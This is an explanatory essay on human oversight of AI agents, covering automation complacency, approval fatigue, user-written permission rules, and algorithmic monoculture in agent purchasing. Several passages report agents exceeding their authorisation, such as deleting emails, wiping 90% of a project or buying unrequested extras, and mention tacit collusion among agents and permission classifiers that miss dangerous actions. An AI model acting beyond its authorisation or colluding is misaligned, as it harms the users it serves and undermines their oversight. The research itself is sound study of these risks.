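Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system, typically one that has worked well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Suppose an agent pays a household's internet bill, and one month the provider charges for a router the household has returned. A complacent household doesn't open the bill. A household with automation bias sees the charge and remembers returning the router, but accepts the charge because the agent marked the bill as correct.

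A reminder to open the bill might help a household that has stopped checking on its agent, but not one that reads the bill and defers to the agent anyway. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which someone does the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. An error of omission can look just like complacency from outside, since in both cases nobody reacts to a problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which scholars had usually treated separately, and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in each.

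### The flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well people noticed them.

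For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, whether high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied. But when watching the systems was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

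So people could monitor the routine well, but stopped doing so when they had other things to do. Parasuraman and Manzey also found, across the research, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A parent who hands the bills to an agent to spend the evening with the children deliberately creates this competition for attention.

The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. It also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A reminder on the set-up screen to check the agent's work will therefore probably achieve little, and asking a spouse to check too may help less than expected.

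Varying the routine's reliability kept people alert, but no company will make its agent less reliable for part of each day. A company could instead plant occasional fake errors, much as airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of ordinary luggage to test screeners. But users who had to catch a fake dinner booking every week might reasonably doubt that the agent was useful.

### Programmers and silent defects

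Unlike an aircraft routine, which either reports a malfunction or stays silent, an AI agent hands over finished work that can look right but be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check such work, starting with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI.

The interviewees checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, and when the AI had done well before. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some had chosen to check less and saw nothing wrong with it for unimportant work. Others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Several described long exchanges in which they kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, so the amount of interaction is a poor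 measure of the quality of oversight.

In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which a set of automatic checks missed, and in the last two it had a defect that the checks caught. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

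One silent defect occurred in a gym-style billing task. The code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, since they could not move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed the silent defects in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 75% for the billing defect to 8% for one that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

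After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed the defect than when they fixed it (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second), so asking users whether they are sure would do little to identify bad approvals. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

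Most of those who missed a defect had tried to check the work. The problem was what they checked:

| What participants did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the automatic tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

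Participants often relied on a weak check, asking the agent whether its own code was right. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. Participants did look, but they gave too much weight to a passing check. This is closer to automation bias than to complacency in the sense of not looking, which explains few of these misses.

Participants improved in the second round after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. They checked about as often as before, but they chose better checks and read the results more accurately. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that practice or the order of the tasks may account for some of the gain. Still, the result is more encouraging than the finding that simple practice does not cure complacency, because these participants had learned that some of their approvals were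 wrong. Users of personal agents seldom find out about such mistakes, since no one will tell a household, for example, that it could have had a better contract.

A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more careful. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that one success is enough to restore trust.

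Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. People who had often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching an agent's mistakes than people who had rarely done so.

The laboratory setting could have made participants either more or less careful than usual. Four of the six tasks began with a defect, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right. But they lost nothing by submitting bad code, and one said afterwards that the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

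Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a new review interface. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Experienced users in the field

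An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show what happens over months of use. The best field data come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops.

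Auto-approval may have grown because people become complacent, trusting an agent that does well and no longer reviewing what it does. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every step.

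Users' reasons for interrupting partly support Anthropic's explanation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, which is supervision. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some interruptions reflected impatience. In 7% of cases, the user had received enough help to go on alone. But the 9% interruption rate doesn't show what happened in the other 91% of turns, some of which could have contained mistakes that looked fine, like the silent defects in the laboratory.

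Anthropic points out two other possible causes. Manual approval is the default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people finding the setting they would have wanted from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input and therefore more interruptions.

The comparison also doesn't show that individual users changed. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from their first week. Following the same people over time would separate the effect of experience from differences between users.

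The company also has an interest in the answer. It argues in the same article against rules that would require a human to approve every action, and its product is more useful when people let it run. That doesn't make the data wrong, but they show at most that experienced users were still involved. They cannot show whether those users caught as many of the agent's mistakes as they would have by approving each step.

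Agents now do some of the monitoring themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent can detect that it is unsure, but not when it has ignored the refunds and treats the work as finished.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Articles about AI agents often report that users approve 93% or 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Both figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about a feature launched on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), gives the 93% figure. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) gives the 97% figure and suggests that many users approve requests by reflex.

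A high approval rate alone cannot show this, just as a low override rate could not show that a committee had stopped evaluating an AI's recommendations. Imagine two users who each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them for actions they would not want. The first reads every request and rejects those 30. The second pays no attention and rejects 30 at random, and therefore catches, on average,

30 × 30/1,000 = 0.9 bad requests.

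Both have approved 97% of requests. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user should approve those.

The company supports its interpretation by noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions. This shows that people are willing to say no. But a plan involves many choices that a user may have preferences about, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject plans more often than single actions.

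In a much better test from the same article, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The drop looks like fatigue, though it could partly be that people who click quickly get through more requests. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people whose own files were at risk might have read more closely, though perhaps not if they had a deadline.

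With these rates, we can estimate the value of the quick approvals considered earlier. A five-second glance at a dinner booking cost slightly less than three cents, and it broke even if it caught one in ten bookings made for the wrong evening. If it catches 13.6% of them, it saves about four cents, which is more than it costs. If it catches 5%, it saves only a cent and a half and is no longer worth making. A company can therefore make its approval requests useless by sending too many.

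Many users have already set their agents to ask for permission less often. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic responded by letting software approve the agent's actions. In auto mode, a program called a classifier reviews each action the agent is about to take and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. An early version did worse on cases from real work, letting through 17% of a small set of 52 actions that had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

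Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make it the default in most of its other Claude apps, which many non-programmers use. These users will see far fewer approval requests, so whether they read each one will matter less. They can still judge the result, but the company's software will check the steps. The software may catch more of the dangerous actions than users did, but it can't determine whether a household would have preferred a different hotel.

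Approvals can do lasting damage if an agent learns from them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. If an agent took thirty approvals from a tired user one evening as permission to stop asking, it would keep acting without approval after the user had rested.

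### From programmers to households

Most of this evidence comes from people operating simulators or writing software, but two studies are closer to what personal agents do. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, in a simulated environment. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and the user took part where necessary. But a plan that only seemed plausible could easily mislead people about how far to trust the agent, just as plausible code misled the programmers.

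*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as an insurance box that is already ticked. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they were supervising an agent. This is evidence against the idea that a person with an agent must be less careful than a person alone. But participants also focused on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the rest of the page, so someone supervising this way may catch a bad step and still never learn about the options the agent passed over. The participants were also there to supervise, whereas a Dot monitors the internet bill unsupervised.

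Households often rely on the price the way the programmers relied on a passing check. The agent reports that the bill has fallen from $70 to $55, which is true and easy to confirm. The silent defect might be a twelve-month contract or a connection that fails during video calls. Most households are beginners at judging such terms, but they are experts on their own groceries and will tell the agent if it buys the wrong cheese. Attention will probably fade most where mistakes are hard to see in the result, as with insurance, subscriptions and contracts.

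Some of this decline in checking is sensible. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a household should ignore many small errors, and the interviewees who checked only important work were roughly following it. The participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* wanted a similar division, in which the agent would search and they would make the financial decisions that were hard to reverse. The risk is that people will check too little without realizing it, since the programmers' confidence suggests that people often can't tell whether they have checked enough.

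Collective oversight may need less attention from each person than individual oversight does. Suppose agents working for 10,000 households all accept a wrong $5 fee, and each household has only a 5% chance of noticing, the rate at which tired testers refused a dangerous command. About 500 households then notice. If one in ten of those complains, the regulator receives

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 50 complaints,

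which is probably enough to start an inquiry, even though 95% of households noticed nothing. But if the same fee hits only the 20 households in one village, one of them notices on average, and the expected number of complaints is 0.1. With full attention it would have been two. Inattention therefore does the most harm to oversight of problems that affect few people. It makes no difference to problems that nobody could see from home, such as a provider that never reaches anyone's shortlist.

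## Whether rules set in advance hold

Rules set in advance seem to address fading attention, because a user needs to concentrate only once to write a good rule. Bounded delegation depends on people setting limits that affect what their agents decide, and on the agents staying within them.

### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) tested the first assumption on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently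 deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading the user's bank transactions and reading their private messages.

Each participant used one of three permission designs:

- With approval of each action (34 people), the user allowed or denied all 18.
- With automated review (44 people), an AI model let eight necessary actions through and left the other ten, including all the overreach, to the user.
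- With standing rules (35 people), the user first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

One might expect people to get the best protection from rules they wrote themselves, but they got the worst:

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
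|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

In Yan's adjusted estimates, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference, which means standing rules let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person, remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions went ahead at a high rate in all three designs, so the groups did not differ simply because one of them refused everything.

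Standing rules cut the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but writing them took time. The adjusted saving compared with approving each action was 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving would probably grow over months of use, since people write the rules once and benefit from them every day.

### How the overreach got through

The 35 people with standing rules faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules stopped 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the users, who approved 133. Users had therefore explicitly consented to 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. The rules worked as written, but participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

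These participants also approved 67% of the overreach that the assistant asked them about, compared with 40% under approval of each action and 46% under automated review. Their approval rate was the highest for each of the seven actions, including the lounge pass (61%, against 32% and 39%).

Selection may explain some of this difference. People with "never" rules did not see the requests those rules blocked, so the people who did see such requests may have been more lenient to begin with. But selection can't explain all of it, because the 40% in the table includes the automatic blocks. Even if users had refused all 15 actions that "allow" rules let through, the group would have blocked only 112 of 245, or 46%.

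Yan's data do not show why people approved so much. Perhaps writing rules makes people feel they have already taken precautions, or perhaps they see a request triggered by their own rule as a sign that the system is working. An experiment could test these explanations by having people write rules and then asking them about every action anyway.

Approving any single unrequested action is not necessarily a mistake. Travel insurance may be a good idea, and all 31 people whose rules referred the airport call to them agreed to it. But all three groups read the same descriptions, and their wishes are unlikely to have differed so much, so the permission design probably influenced some of the answers. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but without them the gap between that group and the group asked to approve each action was even larger, at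 25.0 points.

Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the day began, they said whether the assistant should take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. Under "ask" rules, people who had answered "never" were later asked to approve 56 overreach actions, and they approved 24.

### Preferences and commitments

Yan distinguishes between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Someone who chooses "ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case. Only "allow" and "never" settle decisions in advance. A household that tells its agent to ask before cancelling a contract has postponed the decision until the notification arrives, perhaps on a busy evening.

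"Ask" was often a sensible choice. Before the task, participants had answered questions about two examples from each category, such as paying a small necessary fee and buying an optional extra. In 66 of 140 cases, they wanted the two examples treated differently, and in 53 of those they chose "ask" as the rule. But in another 22 cases they had a consistent, firm view, answering "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, and they set the matching rule in only 11 of them, though 22 cases is a small sample.

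Participants' sense of control did not differ reliably between the designs, so those with standing rules apparently did not notice that they had less protection. Yan therefore suggests that a permission screen preview the requests an "ask" rule would produce and estimate their number.

Software practitioners seem more willing to commit to rules in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about half said they set limits in advance, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Still, 22% refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. That safeguard may weaken with use, since a third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

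Yan also suggests that an agent could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. But if the user gave those approvals out of fatigue rather than trust, as Salerno and colleagues warn may happen, they could well confirm the rule out of fatigue too.

### Firmer rules and better defaults

Defenders of bounded delegation can point to limits in the experiment. It took participants about 11 minutes, and none of them had their own money or data at stake. People might refuse a $25 lounge pass more often if they had to pay for it, though they might also grow more careless after months with an agent. The four categories were broad, so some participants may have chosen "ask" only because they had no narrower rule to choose. Yan also compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the results do not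 isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. The experiment's automated reviewer referred every overreach action to the user, a better record than Anthropic's reviewer had on real cases.

A defender's best answer is that people should use more "never" rules. Both of the actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. If all of them had, it would have stopped another 36 overreach actions, and the share blocked would have risen from 40% to

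(97 + 36) / 245 ≈ 54%,

the same as under automated review.

Spending is harder to control with rules set in advance. A "never" rule would have stopped the ride to the airport along with the insurance and the lounge pass. A limit of $30 per purchase would have been even worse, because it would have blocked the $35 ride and allowed the insurance and the lounge pass, which nobody had requested. The price does not show whether the user asked for something, so the rule would have to be "buy only what I asked for". A bank can enforce a spending limit, but only the agent, or another AI model checking it, can interpret that rule.

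Companies could also make "never" the default for private information and let users relax it. Yan's rule screen had no defaults. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 59% said they would never let an agent into their email or other personal information, so many people might welcome a strict default. But a personal agent that cannot read email can do little of what Meta and OpenAI advertise, so neither company is likely to make "never" the default.

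Asking for permission at better moments might help too. Commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant requests, an AI guardrail that users cannot always control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). In an experiment with 48 people described in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% preferred to confirm an agent's steps partway through a task instead of only at the end, and doing so cut task time by 13.5%. This makes requests less of a nuisance, though people could still approve the wrong ones.

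### Whether agents obey the rules

The second assumption is that agents will stay within the limits people set. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found encouraging evidence for it in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether the agents did more than the user had asked, for instance by deleting the only backup of some passwords. Claude Code never overreached when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overreached in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement.

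Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for test design, because an agent that follows a list of permissions has not shown that it can work out the limits itself. This also suggests that stating limits works, which is good news for users. But users have to think of the limits first, and someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may forget that it contains the backup.

How often an agent overreaches also depends on the software around the model. Agents that ask before continuing overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for more permissive ones. One model's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which agent it ran in.

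Results are less reassuring for a wider range of tasks, including shopping, travel and personal finance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested four AI models on 286 tasks and found that they exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In a typical case, a user asks which emails she could delete and the agent deletes some of them. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference. In matched tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

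Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, so their one-in-five rate is not a good estimate for everyday errands. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. This difference is only a correlation, and the simulated user refused every action outside the agent's authority. Yan's participants approved at least 40% of such actions, so consulting real people would probably prevent less overreach.

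A stricter approach is to have software block forbidden actions, so that obedience doesn't depend on the model. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public files of programmers' standing instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in the files had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. Software can block a particular command, for example, but "never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgement about what counts as a secret.

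Some programmers may have added checks, so a rule without a matching control may still be enforced. But the person writing the file cannot tell from it which rules the software will enforce. A household could have the same problem with its agent. "Never pay more than $60 a month" and "never sign up with an unreliable provider" look equally firm on a settings screen, though a payment system could enforce the first but not the second.

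### What goes wrong in practice

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, which may overlap with the 80, the agent did ask, but its request did not make clear what the action would do, so reading it carefully would hardly have helped.

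In 56 reports the agent failed to follow the user's instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, and in 28 cases software had dropped them from its working context while condensing a long session. A personal agent working on a standing assignment for months could lose its instructions the same way unless the company stores them outside the conversation.

Rigid policies contributed to the problems in 130 of the reports, by being either too loose or too strict. One user switched off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This is a problem for firm "never" rules, because people have a reason to turn off a rule that blocks work they want done. The reports come from cases where something had gone wrong or someone had found a flaw, so they show how limits fail but not how often.

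Zhong and colleagues conclude that policies fixed in advance work badly for agents, because nobody can predict which files a task will need. Their alternative is a file system that holds an agent's changes as a draft until the user accepts them. It prompts the user when the agent tries to open a sensitive file, and the user can refine the rules during the task. Agents noticed and undid the damage themselves in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

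This is still bounded delegation, but it relies more on being able to reverse a decision and less on foresight. A shopping agent could similarly hold an order for a few hours before placing it. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Neither delay would help if the agent has already read a private message. Somebody also still has to look at the draft before accepting it.

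### Rules for one agent and results for many

Even if every household wrote firm rules and every agent obeyed them, the regional internet company could still close, because each rule governs only one household's agent.

Research on groups of AI agents has found similar gaps. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents pursuing their own goals within the rules can settle into patterns that harm the whole system, such as tacit collusion, and that warnings or norms in their instructions often don't prevent this. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a comparison of single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow Anthropic's principles for Claude. The organisations were better at reaching business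 goals but worse on ethical criteria.

The agents in the internet example need not interact. A public-spirited household might add a rule such as "don't leave a provider if our leaving would make it close". Its agent could obey the rule and still switch, because losing one of 400,000 customers practically never closes a company. The other 67,000 agents could follow the same rule and also switch. To protect the company, a rule would have to depend on how many customers were leaving, and no household's agent has that figure.

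## Whether delegated choices become alike and who can correct the total

The 67,000 agents in the internet example act alike because their households gave them the same instruction, but agents can also act alike because they run on the same model. Sharing a model matters most when households have stopped checking their agents' choices. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel out in the total, since some households overpay one shop and some another, but a mistake that all the agents make adds up across households.

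### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster, and even if it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

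In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluators or an algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. The two firms' evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose one of three candidates is strong and the other two are equally weak. A firm's own evaluators put the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For the algorithm the figures are 68%, 16% and 16%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, so the chance that either gets the strong candidate is

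68% + 16% = 84%.

If both use their own evaluators, the first firm to choose gets the strong candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm consults a fresh list, which puts the strong candidate above the remaining weak one 70% of the time. The chance is then

60% + 40% × 70% = 88%.

Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. If its competitor uses the algorithm, a firm gets the strong candidate 42% of the time by using it too and 41% by using its own evaluators. If its competitor doesn't, the figures are 49% and 44%.

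Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, which makes an independent ranking useful. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

The result applies to personal agents when they compete for things that run out, such as apartments, restaurant tables and used cars. Even then, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Internet connections are less scarce, since a thousand households can buy the same plan, but similar choices do damage in that market by moving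 so many customers at once.

### The effective number of choosers

A standard formula gives the number of independent choosers that a group is worth. If n people choose and the average correlation between any two of their choices is r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a million users and r = 0.1, that is

1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

Adding more users hardly changes the result, because for large n the formula approaches 1/r.

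The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each choice has variance v, the average of n independent choices has variance v/n. If every pair of choices has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent choosers whose average would have that same variance.

If a million shoppers choose independently between two equally good soups, each soup's share will typically be within about 0.05 percentage points of half. If the correlation between any two shoppers' choices is r = 0.1, the typical deviation is about 16 points, so one soup could easily take two-thirds of the market without being any better, and the other might be discontinued.

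The formula assumes that every choice counts equally and varies equally. When one household spends ten times as much as its neighbour, the first assumption fails and the effective number is even smaller. The formula also treats all correlation the same, whatever the cause. When people buy umbrellas on the same rainy day, for example, their choices are highly correlated, but the correlation is harmless.

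A correlation of 0.1 can arise even if no agent dominates the market. Suppose each agent makes all its users choose alike, and different agents' choices are unrelated. Then the correlation, r, is the sum of the agents' squared market shares, which competition authorities calculate for other industries. Ten equally popular agents give r = 0.1. A single agent with 32% of users also gives about 0.1 if everyone else decides independently.

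Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula to copies of a small language model that bet on which of two answers to a question was right. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. Markets with 40 copies were no more accurate than one copy answering alone. Part of the cause was training that pushes a model toward answers people prefer. In two otherwise comparable versions of another model, adding this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

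Errors from different companies' models had a correlation of 0.40. That is an improvement, but at that level even an unlimited number of rival models would be equivalent to only 1/0.40 = 2.5 independent forecasters. However, these were small models, and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which all the models may have learned from similar training data.

Larger models appear more alike, though the way their errors were measured may exaggerate this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that measured sameness depends on the baseline assumed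 for independence and on the choice of models and questions. An auditor who reports a single correlation for shopping agents should have to state both.

### What agents buy

The most direct evidence on purchases comes from Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online shop with eight categories of goods, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. Each category page showed eight products from Amazon in two rows of four. They told AI agents to choose a good product for "a typical person". To see what drove the choices, they created 500 versions of each page, shuffling the products and randomly changing prices, ratings and labels.

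The models differed in what they bought. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. In some categories demand was concentrated, and no model ever bought certain brands of stapler.

With these shares, even a small correlation sharply reduces the effective number of independent decisions. Suppose one of the three models, picked at random, bought watches for everybody. The correlation between two households' decisions about the Fitbit would be about 0.04, and a million households would be equivalent to about 24 independent ones. Something like this random draw happens whenever a company updates its agent. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top.

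Position had large effects in general. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner did about five times as well in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped, and the effects persisted when the agents received a plain list instead of a web page. The table shows what the estimates imply for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

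| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Columns the model favoured | Middle two | First | Third and fourth |

A position bias pushes every agent toward the same product if the shop shows everyone the same order, but it mostly cancels out across households if the shop shuffles the order for each visitor. The shop's ranking therefore has more influence on the total than any household's settings, as does the badge the shop awards.

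Sellers can also exploit the habits that agents share. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents. The rewrite had no significant effect in three-quarters of cases, but with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, one mousepad's market share rose by 21.8 percentage points. Advertisers have always tried to persuade human readers too, but those readers differ from one another more than copies of one model do.

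The study did not test people for comparison, and people also favour products at the top of a page. Its instruction to buy for a typical person removed the reasons real households choose differently from one another. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' demand may be more uniform than people's, but describes the effect on consumer markets as underexplored.

### Taking the first offer

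Meta expects consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated such a market. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among up to 300 businesses, whose agents answered questions and made offers. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities at the lowest price.

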